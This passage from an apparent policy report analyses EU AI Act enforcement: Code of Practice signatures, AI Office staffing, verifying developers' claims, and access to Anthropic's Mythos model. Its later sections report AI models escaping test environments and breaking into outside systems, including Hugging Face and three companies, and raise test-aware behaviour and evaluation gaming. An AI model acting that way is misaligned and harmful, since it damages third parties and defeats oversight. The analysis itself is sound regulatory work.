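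Rightsholders, safety groups and non-signatories such as Meta are not members of the Taskforce, though it may seek outside views. The AI Office could reduce this imbalance by publishing in full every interpretation it gives to members, since a high-level summary may omit details that another company needs.

### The choice for a developer

Suppose a competitor of Heron's developer, the imaginary signatory from the previous section, plans a model of the same size but refuses to sign the Code.

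| | Heron's developer, which signed | The competitor, which refused |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying the Commission of the model | Within two weeks | Within two weeks |
| Safety plan | A framework with the contents that the Code requires | Its own format, with an explanation of why the measures are sufficient |
| Outside evaluators | Required unless an exception applies | Not expressly required by the Act, but the AI Office is more likely to ask for access |
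| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" |
| Influence on how the AI Office reads the Code | Can join the Taskforce | Public consultations |

The competitor mainly gains freedom to argue about what the Act requires. For example, it could tell the Court of Justice that the Act does not require independent evaluators, or that three weeks was a reasonable time to investigate an incident before reporting it. It could also keep its development plans private unless the Commission asked for them. But it would have to build and defend its own method of complying, without knowing whether the Commission would accept it.

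A large developer can afford the lawyers for this, but it may also have the most to lose from a long dispute. Heron's developer pays for outside evaluators and discloses more, but Article 55 requires both companies to do much of the remaining work, such as testing their models and securing the weights.

A developer could follow most of the Code without signing it. Its gap analysis, which compares its own measures with the Code's, would then be short, and it would avoid formally committing to the Code. But it wouldn't get the increased trust that the Commission offers signatories, so this option best suits a company that objects to only a few measures. If its objections were confined to particular chapters, it could sign the rest, as xAI did when it signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

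Signing matters less for providers of small open-source models. The Act already exempts them from most documentation requirements, so signing would help them mainly with their copyright policies.

### What the signatures show

A signature is weak evidence that a company consents to supranational oversight. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act and apply to Google and Meta alike, even though Meta did not sign. Google signed despite its complaints about both the Act and the Code. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quotes Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who feared that the Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe. Mistral also signed, although it was among the companies that had asked in July 2025 for a pause.

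The law behind the Code influenced the companies' decisions to sign. They signed in the weeks before their legal duties began, and almost everything the Commission offered in return was an easier way to meet those duties. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but Meta refused, which shows that the pressure had limits.

The Code's terms also made signing easier. Most of the frontier signatories had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code lets them set their own risk tiers. But these terms do not fully explain who signed, because Meta had also published a framework, in February 2025, and did not sign.

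At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them, but no regulator could enforce these promises. The Code's safety chapter builds on the same idea, but its signatories send the evidence to an authority with power over them. Neither Meta nor Zhipu signed the chapter.

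This suggests that binding oversight discouraged some companies from signing the Code and gave others a reason to sign. The comparison is imperfect because the Code is far more detailed than the Seoul promises, and American politics changed between the two.

Most frontier developers probably signed because the law required every provider to choose some method of compliance, and following the Code was less work than designing their own. A body without binding law should therefore not expect a similar code to attract the same companies on the same terms. The next revision of the Code could show how much the law contributes. If the Commission proposes a stricter text, such as one with common minimum risk tiers, and the frontier developers sign again, that would show that the law is a strong incentive. If several of them leave, the mild terms of 2025 probably mattered more.

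## Staff, experts and the capacity to check developers' claims

When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, 36 or 37 of the AI Office's roughly 145 staff worked in its safety unit, which reads the frameworks and Model Reports that developers submit. Press reports often confuse the two numbers.

### How many people supervise models

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff. The Law Society Gazette reported that they would be in place when the Office began work that June, but *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, an account of the same announcement by the law firm Soulier Avocats, says that the Office would "ultimately" employ that many.

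The AI Office took about two years to grow to more than 140 staff. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125, with plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The European Commission's web page still listed "more than 125" in 2026. Agence Europe reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. In August, a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

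In October, a story by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express put the Office's total staff at only about 125. The Office is unlikely to have lost 20 people in two months, and AFP probably took the number from the Commission's web page.

Most of these people do not supervise models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in the two enforcement units (Regulation and Compliance, and AI Safety). For the safety unit alone, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cites a September New York Times article that gives about 40. The small differences could come from staff turnover or from whether a count includes trainees and experts on loan from national governments.

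| Date | Whole Office | Both enforcement units | Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 (planned) | | | Soulier Avocats |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | | | Transformer |
| May 2026 | More than 125 | | | European Commission |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | | More than 40 | Agence Europe |
| Late July and August 2026 | About 145 | 71 | 36 or 37 | Dagens PS, Politis, Stan, tportal |
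| September 2026 | | | About 40 | Uuk |
| October 2026 | About 125 | | | The New Indian Express |

Even 71 is too high a count of model supervisors, because the Regulation and Compliance unit, with about 35 people, also works with national authorities to apply the rest of the AI Act consistently.

The numbers for new posts overlap too. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are almost certainly the roughly 40 posts the Commission had just advertised for 2027, so none of the new staff were at work when enforcement began. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan for 53 more staff, partly for the extra supervision under the AI Omnibus and partly to run a sandbox, where companies test AI systems under a regulator's oversight. Some of the roughly 40 posts may well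 be part of that plan.

### Why hiring is hard

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises the 40 posts, which are for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists would build and run model evaluations and investigate possible infringements in teams with lawyers. The call lists the right skills, from protecting model weights to assessing biological risks and loss of control, but the terms are less impressive. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six, and all the posts are in Brussels. The posts also depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment.

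Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found that earlier AI Office vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so this can be a good salary for a lawyer or an academic. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million, and the Commission's rigid pay scales leave managers little room to improve an offer.

The procedure is also slow. Applicants have to register with EPSO, the EU's recruitment office, and separately send the Commission an expression of interest. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches these expressions of interest for the best matches and may invite those applicants to a multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee a job. The call closed on 8 September 2026 for posts that open during 2027, so a successful applicant could wait from four months to more than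 a year. Uuk told Transformer in 2025 that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

Applicants must also be EU citizens who know two EU languages. This rules out most British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers, including many of the people who have tested an advanced model. The EU's staff rules allow the Commission to make exceptions for non-citizens, but the call does not offer any. Managers also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires it. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that there are very few European AI experts and that many have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris. A branch of the safety unit in Paris might attract people who would not move to Brussels.

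Under the six-year limit, a specialist who starts in January 2027 has to leave by January 2033 unless the Commission finds them a different kind of post. Some turnover is useful because new arrivals bring recent experience of how developers work. But the Office would also lose people just as they had become experienced investigators, and they would probably go to work for the companies they had supervised.

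The Office has still hired good people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit's early staff included Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's institute. Keeping them is harder, and at least two employees left for the UK institute in 2025.

Senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, a period that includes all the drafting of the Code of Practice. Lucilla Sioli, who leads the whole AI Office, ran the unit during that time. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official, to head it. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. An official who knows how to get a decision through the Commission may be a reasonable choice, provided that someone senior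 also knows the science of AI safety.

### The Scientific Panel, the lead adviser and contractors

The lead scientific adviser was meant to provide that knowledge. In 2024, Petropoulos and Reddel's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* urged the Commission to look outside its own staff for the role, because it was very unlikely to employ a leading AI scientist already. It also warned that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other staff. Within a few months of their creation, the British AI safety institute had attracted people with decades of combined experience at frontier companies, and its American counterpart had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to lead its safety work.

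Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford, according to Verdict. He works on verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that a system behaves as intended. He is the kind of outsider that Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, but he arrived after the experts had finished the Code.

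The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers, held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. According to Uuk, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Its members send alerts about systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models and which ones to classify as having systemic risk. The panel gives the Office access to specialists it could not hire, including some who would not give up a university post for a one-year contract. But most members have other jobs, so while they can recommend a test for biological risks, they cannot spend a month running it every time a developer releases a model.

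Contractors can do more of that work. The OECD lists commissioning research on AI safety among the Office's tasks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, covering each of the Code's four specified risks, wider social risks and software for testing AI agents. Contractors can pay market salaries and employ people of any nationality, which avoids two of the Office's main hiring problems. But they recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else, and the Commission needs enough skilled staff of its own to notice when a contractor has run a poor test.

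Virkkunen also mentioned support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That should help with cyberattacks, but ENISA has no comparable expertise in manipulation or biological weapons.

### The UK institute and the DSA team

The UK AI Security Institute said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. A year later, the AI Office's safety unit had perhaps a third as many technical staff, an estimate based on Virkkunen's statement that most of its 40 or so staff had technical backgrounds. Transformer cites figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, showing that the UK institute started with £100 million and the AI Office with €46.5 million.

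The UK institute has been able to pay more than standard civil-service rates, and it hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Its task is also easier in one respect, because it does not have to prepare legal cases or defend them in court. Even so, its example shows that a European government can build a large technical team quickly if it relaxes its ordinary staff rules. The Commission could do the same for a few dozen technical posts without changing the terms for its other staff.

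The Commission's own DSA team is closer in purpose. The Commission planned to expand it to about 200 people by the end of 2025 to supervise roughly 25 very large platforms and search engines, or about eight people for each service. If the Code's chairs were right to expect 5 to 15 companies to develop models with systemic risk, the two AI enforcement units have between 5 and 14 people for each company. By this measure the AI units do not look understaffed, but they are also responsible for dozens of smaller GPAI providers and much of the rest of the AI Act.

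The bigger difference is funding. The largest platforms pay an annual fee to cover the Commission's estimated costs of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The fee was expected to raise about €45 million in its first year, almost as much as the AI Office's starting budget. Meta and TikTok challenged it, and in September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set their first fees. The court accepted the principle of a fee but objected to the type of legal act the Commission had used to set the calculation method. It left the fees in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake.

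The AI Act's GPAI chapter has no such fee. Uuk mentions that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so it can charge OpenAI for supervising ChatGPT under the DSA but not for supervising the model behind it. A fee on GPAI providers would be easy to justify, since a small number of wealthy companies cause most of the work. It should not copy the DSA's cap, because a company without profits pays nothing under that cap and several leading AI developers have run at a loss for years. A fee based on turnover or training compute would be more reliable.

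The Office charges no fee, so it depends on the EU budget and therefore on the member states. In February 2026 nine governments, including those of Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, asked the Commission to drop its plan to add about 2,500 staff across all its departments between 2028 and 2034, which would cost about €1.4 billion. Lidovky.cz's *Evropská komise by si měla utáhnout opasek* reports that they wanted the Commission to save money as national administrations have to. Their request was not aimed at the AI Office, whose 40 posts would be less than 2% of such an increase. But every member state must agree to the long-term budget, so a government can help keep the Office small even though it cannot veto a fine on one of its companies.

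### How many supervisors would be enough

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, up from 36, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Dagens PS reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably require more than 150 people. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 people across the compliance and safety units. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, those two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027.

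The number of staff the Office needs depends mainly on how many models it is supposed to test itself. Suppose that ten developers each release three models with systemic risk a year, and the Office tests all of them for the four specified risks. If each risk takes three evaluators the 20 business days that the Code suggests, one model requires 240 working days, and 30 models require 7,200. At 220 working days a year, that is full-time work for about 33 people, which would leave the safety unit with almost nobody to read Model Reports, follow up incidents or prepare cases. If the Office tested one model in three, 11 evaluators would be enough.

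A staff of about 160 makes sense for an authority that independently tests most of the important models. The present unit can check documents and test a few models. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and driven by complaints until the team grows.

Observers disagree somewhat about where the AI Office should concentrate its resources. Chloé Touzet of the French non-profit SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that regulators should focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in Dagens PS against spending all the supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because these make headlines. Because the Office has so few staff, Touzet's approach is the better starting point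 for safety testing. It need not take resources from copyright or discrimination cases, which lawyers can often pursue without testing a model.

### What rests on developers' own declarations

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's checks usually start from a provider's own documents. Almost everything the AI Office knows at the start of a case therefore comes from the company it is checking.

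In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the member states' governments meet. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much compute a company used and how its model scored in evaluations.

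| What the developer declares | What the Office can check on paper | What it would need to confirm the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Whether the total fits the reported chips, training time, model size and data | Detailed logs of the training run, or records from the company that owns the data centre |
| Evaluation results | Samples of the model's output, and the results of similar models | Access to the model, and staff or contractors to repeat the tests |
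| Protection of the weights | Written policies and reports from security auditors | An inspection or a simulated attack |
| Serious incidents | Press reports, complaints and information from whistleblowers | The company's internal logs |

Even a claim about training compute, which is a single number, can be hard to check without detailed logs. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of at most about 10^15 operations a second. Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run. If they averaged 40% of the maximum, the total would be about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold for systemic risk. At 35%, the total would be about 9.1 × 10^24, just below the threshold. An official who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell which side of it the run fell on.

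Under Article 91, the Commission can demand those logs only from the model's provider, not from the cloud company that rented out the chips. Tax authorities also rely on what people declare, but they can check it against what employers and banks report. Extending Article 91 to cloud companies would give the AI Office a similar second source and would require little extra paperwork.

Evaluation results are harder to check. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that solved 33 of 60 hacking tasks, wrongly marked six of the successes as failures. It would report 27 successes, or 45%, and stay below the 50% threshold it had set for stricter safeguards. If each task produced one output and the Model Report contained the minimum of five random samples, there would be only about a 42% chance that the samples included at least one of the six errors, and an official would still have to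 recognise it. Repeating the whole test would be much more reliable, but would require access to the model and several weeks of specialists' time.

The Office depends on companies to report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for a Chinese business news site. The AI Office's whistleblower tool could help, because employees often know about a problem before their company reports it.

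Declarations still have some value, because a developer risks a fine if it gives the Commission false information, and a written statement is useful evidence if the truth comes out later. But the threat of a fine only deters false statements if developers believe the Office might detect them. Regularly checking a few randomly chosen claims would probably do more to keep developers honest than reading every report in detail.

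The Commission had answered earlier criticism of its resources mainly with staff numbers, in Virkkunen's reply to Parliament and in the call for 40 more staff. In October its spokesman Thomas Regnier defended the rules as "fully fit for purpose" but did not address staffing. Benifei, in the same New Indian Express article, asked for more resources and technical staff for the AI Office. The July call does not say how many of the 40 posts will go to technology specialists. If half do, the Office will gain 20 people who could check developers' technical claims.

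## Getting access to models controlled from outside Europe

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Five months later, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to a version of it through negotiation. By then the Commission had a legal power to demand access to models, but does not appear to have used it.

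### From the April preview to version 5.1

Anthropic gave about 40 partner organisations access to the Mythos preview through Project Glasswing. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute was the only partner outside the United States. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, partners could use the model only for defensive work, and found more than 10,000 critical software flaws with it in one month. Anthropic reported a 72.4% success rate when the model tried to exploit flaws without human help. The rate for its earlier Opus 4.6 was close to zero.

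The Commission negotiated with Anthropic for several weeks, and after a meeting in San Francisco in late May the company offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. On 1 June the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the offer but spoke only of potential future access. According to diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, it was unclear what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. This worry was reasonable because software has to be sent to Anthropic's computers before a model running there can search it for flaws, so ENISA might have had to reveal the weak points of European systems to a foreign company.

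On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. The government suspected that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic disputed. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* explains. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

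Some organisations kept access to the April preview, which by then had about 200 users. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, and that ENISA was cut off.

ENISA probably lost an offer of access, since it is doubtful that it ever had working access. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had given ENISA access at the start of June. But a later Bloomberg story, carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), describes only a proposal in May, followed by months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. The later account fits Regnier's cautious wording on 1 June.

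In late June a senior EU official discussed the ban in Washington. Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also raised it with the Trump administration and with Anthropic. The White House later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they would get access to Mythos. No public evidence shows whether the European talks influenced that decision.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The long delay therefore did not apply to every American developer.

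Anthropic had released version 5.1 nine days earlier, but ENISA did not get access to it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new version was better at cybersecurity and biology and that Anthropic reserved it for verified organisations. A single unnamed source in the Business Standard story said the UK institute did not get access either. Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders do not know whether the company or the US government decided to withhold it.

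### Three kinds of access

ENISA's agreement, the AI Office's legal power and ordinary commercial availability differ in who decides, what the access is for and how deep it goes. News reports on Mythos often treat the three as the same thing.

| | ENISA's access | Access for an AI Office evaluation | Ordinary availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement with Anthropic | Article 92 of the AI Act | The provider's choice to offer the model |
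| Purpose | Cyber defence | Checking compliance and investigating systemic risks | Whatever the terms of use allow |
| Depth | As agreed | Up to the level of the provider's own employees | The product with its normal safeguards |
| Start | September 2026 for Mythos 5 | 2 August 2026 | June 2026 for Fable 5, with an interruption |
| Who can refuse or end it | Anthropic or the US government | The provider must comply or risk a fine | The provider, its home government or, on legal grounds, the Commission |

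BDM, for example, describes ENISA's testing as part of Article 55, which it wrongly presents as a power for regulators to examine models directly. Article 55 sets out providers' own duties, and the power to demand access is in Article 92. Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement", not to any legal order.

While the Commission was negotiating in May and June, it had no power to compel Anthropic. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access to models would "become mandatory" where necessary once the Commission's powers began in August.

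ENISA's work could still help the AI Office. Since May, Project Glasswing partners have been able to share their findings with regulators, and ENISA already supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. If ENISA's own agreement also allows sharing, its results could help the AI Office decide which abilities to examine under Article 92. But ENISA would have produced those results under conditions controlled by Anthropic.

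### Whether the Commission has used its power

By late November 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered a provider to give it access to a model. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had so far asked only for information. Virkkunen told journalists on 9 November that the Commission always starts with information requests and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The open letter to the European Council that Uuk summarised later that month urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations followed such requests, which suggests that no evaluations were known to be under way.

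The AI Office would have to consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and Uuk's account of the Board's meeting on 18 November also mentions no such consultation. None of this is conclusive, because the Commission does not have to announce an access request and a provider may prefer to keep one quiet.

The power could have influenced Anthropic without a formal request, because a company that expects an order may prefer to cooperate first. ENISA got access less than six weeks after the power took effect. But the American government had also eased its restrictions by then, which is a simpler explanation. A company anxious to avoid an order would also have had a reason to include version 5.1.

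### When the model runs on servers abroad

A provider that sells a model in the EU has to comply with an access request even if it keeps the model entirely in the United States. The Commission can address the request to the company or its EU representative. Most testing can be done over the internet without moving the weights.

Slow or limited access could still disrupt an evaluation. If the AI Office gave a model 60 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt, the model would write 600 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, this would take about 69 days in a single session, or about three and a half days with 20 sessions running at once. The European Commission's implementing regulation therefore allows an access decision to set a deadline and minimum requirements for speed and capacity.

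Officials who test a model remotely also cannot see which version is running on the provider's servers. A provider could connect them to a more cautious version than the one its customers use. The AI Office could check for this by sending some of the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the answers, but small differences would prove little because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

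Evaluators need deeper access to a model to answer some questions. For example, they might want to examine its internal state to find out whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. They could do this on the provider's computers, remotely or at its offices. But EU officials have no authority to enter a building in California against the owner's will, because international law does not allow one government to enforce its orders on another's territory without that government's consent.

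If a provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it and collect the money from its assets in the EU, but American courts generally do not collect penalties for foreign governments. The threat of a fine therefore works best against a company with substantial European revenue, which also has the most to lose if the Commission restricts its model. For a company like Anthropic, having servers outside Europe is mainly a practical difficulty.

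### When the home government forbids foreign access

The directive of 12 June came seven weeks before the Commission's powers began. If it had come in September, the Commission could have ordered Anthropic to open Mythos 5 to European evaluators, and Anthropic could have complied only by defying its own government.

Article 92 of the AI Act contains no exception for foreign law, so the order would be valid. Punishing Anthropic for ignoring it would be harder, because a fine requires intent or negligence and Anthropic would argue that it had no choice. EU competition law accepts a similar defence when a state has forced a company to act, but the courts interpret it narrowly. Nobody has tested this defence under the Act.

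A sensible first step would be to ask the provider to apply to its government for permission. The Commission could do this in a structured dialogue before it requests access. A provider that had not applied would have a much weaker excuse for not giving access.

Larger fines would not solve the problem. Wilful breaches of the main American export-control law can carry up to 20 years in prison, and if the June directive rested on that law, no European fine would persuade an executive to ignore the directive.

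Sending European evaluators to San Francisco would not help either, because the directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were. The Commission might have more success appointing American experts who work in the United States. Article 92 does not require outside experts to be EU citizens. The US government could still object if these experts sent the Commission a detailed account of how the model breaks into software, but it would have less reason to object to a summary of the results.

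The Commission's strongest sanction, taking a model off the EU market, also has little effect if the home government has already cut off European customers. The sanction would matter more if Washington let Anthropic sell a model in Europe but forbade it to give foreign officials the weights or a version without safeguards. The Commission could then restrict sales if it had enough evidence of a breach or a serious risk. But European businesses would suffer from a dispute between two governments, and the Commission would have to convince the Court of Justice that the restriction was proportionate.

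The EU also has a "blocking statute" from 1996, which forbids European companies from obeying listed American sanctions. The Commission could try to add export controls on AI to the list. That might bind a developer's European subsidiary, but the parent company in the United States controls the model. In practice the Commission would have to negotiate an exemption with the American government, as it tried to do in June. An exemption would be easier to obtain before a crisis, for example through a standing agreement that lets named evaluators keep their access during a ban.

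### When the provider does not offer the model in the EU

Article 92 covers GPAI models, and the Act's definition, reproduced by SpringLex, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. If a provider keeps a model out of the EU entirely, the Commission normally has no power to demand access to it. The Commission can ask for voluntary access or examine the provider's other models, but it cannot threaten a fine or a sales ban.

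Providers of models with systemic risk must assess them before release, but it is unsettled whether the Commission may test them itself at that stage. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) is therefore too broad in reporting that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission has a better argument for testing a model early if the provider has notified it of the model and plans to sell it in the EU, since some duties begin during training.

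A Commission official has also claimed that the Act applies if a model under test escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Lawyers contest this, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Even if the official is right, the AI Office could use this ground to demand access to an unreleased model only after the model had escaped and affected the EU market.

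A model can be on the EU market without a public launch. Under EU product law, supplying something for use in the course of business generally counts, even if it is free and only a few customers receive it. If Anthropic gave Mythos to a European company on such terms, the Commission could argue that it was on the market. The Commission would have a weaker case based on ENISA's access alone, because Anthropic could say it was lending the model to a public agency for testing.

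The AI Office might also get access to Mythos 5.1 through Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released at the same time. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. If Fable 5.1 is likewise the public version of Mythos 5.1, and is on sale in the EU, the Commission could demand the same access to it that Anthropic's employees have, including access to a version without the public safeguards. That version might be very close or identical to Mythos 5.1.

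Anthropic could reply that Fable and Mythos are separate models. Whether they are would depend on how it trained them, but the Commission's guidelines favour treating a model that its provider trains further as the same model. This route is a more promising way to get access to the current version than more talks about ENISA, unless the American government forbids it.

A provider can still avoid the AI Office by staying out of Europe. Under the guidelines, if the provider has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, that second company counts as the model's provider. The second company would then have to answer the AI Office's questions about a model whose weights it has never held.

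### What the UK institute's access shows about legal powers

The UK institute was testing Mythos in April, when the EU had neither an agreement for access nor the legal power to require it. The institute relies on developers' agreement, so it has to offer them something in return, such as skilled testing that helps them find problems. This approach worked faster than the Commission's diplomacy, and probably faster than a formal order would have.

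For version 5.1, the two bodies seem to have ended up in the same position. If the report about the UK institute is correct, its early access gave it no right to later versions. It can ask again, but it has no recourse if the answer is no.

Whether the Commission could do better depends on who kept the two bodies out. An order could change the decision if Anthropic made it, but if the US government did, the Commission would face the conflict of laws described above and might achieve no more than the British. An order for version 5.1, or for Fable 5.1 without its safeguards, would therefore test the EU's legal power much better than ENISA's agreement has.

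The Commission has a reason to hesitate before ordering access, because an order could damage the voluntary cooperation that ENISA depends on. It could reduce that risk by agreeing with each provider in advance which tests will be voluntary and when it will issue an order. But if it never orders access for fear of losing that cooperation, its position will be little different from the UK institute's.

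### The Commission's planned test facilities

On 7 July 2026, while American restrictions on the models were still a live issue, the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* lists its planned measures with their dates, and three of them concern access and testing:

| Planned measure | Who it is for | Target date |
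|---|---|---|
| An EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cyber risks | The AI Office and outside evaluators | 2027 |
| A "blueprint" setting conditions for access to models with advanced cyber abilities | European organisations that want to use them for defence | Last quarter of 2026 |
| A secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, built by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Operators in sectors such as energy, health and finance | Last quarter of 2026 |

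The evaluation capacity matters most for supervising providers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse while leveraging its potential*, the Commission plans to set it up through a dedicated call and expects it to strengthen outside assessments of what models can do. The secure platform would instead let a hospital or power company test an AI tool on a simulated network before using it on a real one.

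Little is known about progress. In mid-September a spokesman said the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, but would not discuss details or model versions, etailment reported, citing the German technology site Heise. The AI Office briefed an advisory forum on the action plan in November. The European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a web page last updated on 24 November, still described the facilities and the blueprint as planned, although two of the three were due within about five weeks.

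A facility of its own would let the AI Office keep its test questions confidential from developers and have a model attack a simulated network that has no connection to real systems. This isolation has to be reliable, because the models that attacked outside companies in the summer of 2026 had escaped their developers' own test environments.

The facility would be less useful for testing a copy of the model itself. The AI Office would need computers powerful enough to run a frontier model and enough security to justify asking a developer for the weights. Sending the weights to Europe could also require an American export licence. During a ban like the one in June, a well-equipped European laboratory might still be unable to obtain Mythos for testing, so the Commission should settle the terms of remote access before the laboratory opens in 2027.

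## The first information requests and the incidents of summer 2026

By 2 December 2026, four months after the Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers began, it had sent two known rounds of information requests but had not announced an evaluation, an order, formal proceedings or a fine. The first round went to companies around the world in late August. The second, on 6 November, went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations' computers during tests.

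### The incidents

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had got into the computers of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

More cases came to light in September. OpenAI models had escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents had also spent two months of the spring exchanging messages on an abandoned German-language wiki, in about 18,000 posts. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google then admitted that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. The model had found information online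 and guessed passwords during a test.

Most of these incidents began in tests, not in products customers were using. This makes them awkward cases for the AI Act, which mainly regulates what companies put on the market.

### The August requests

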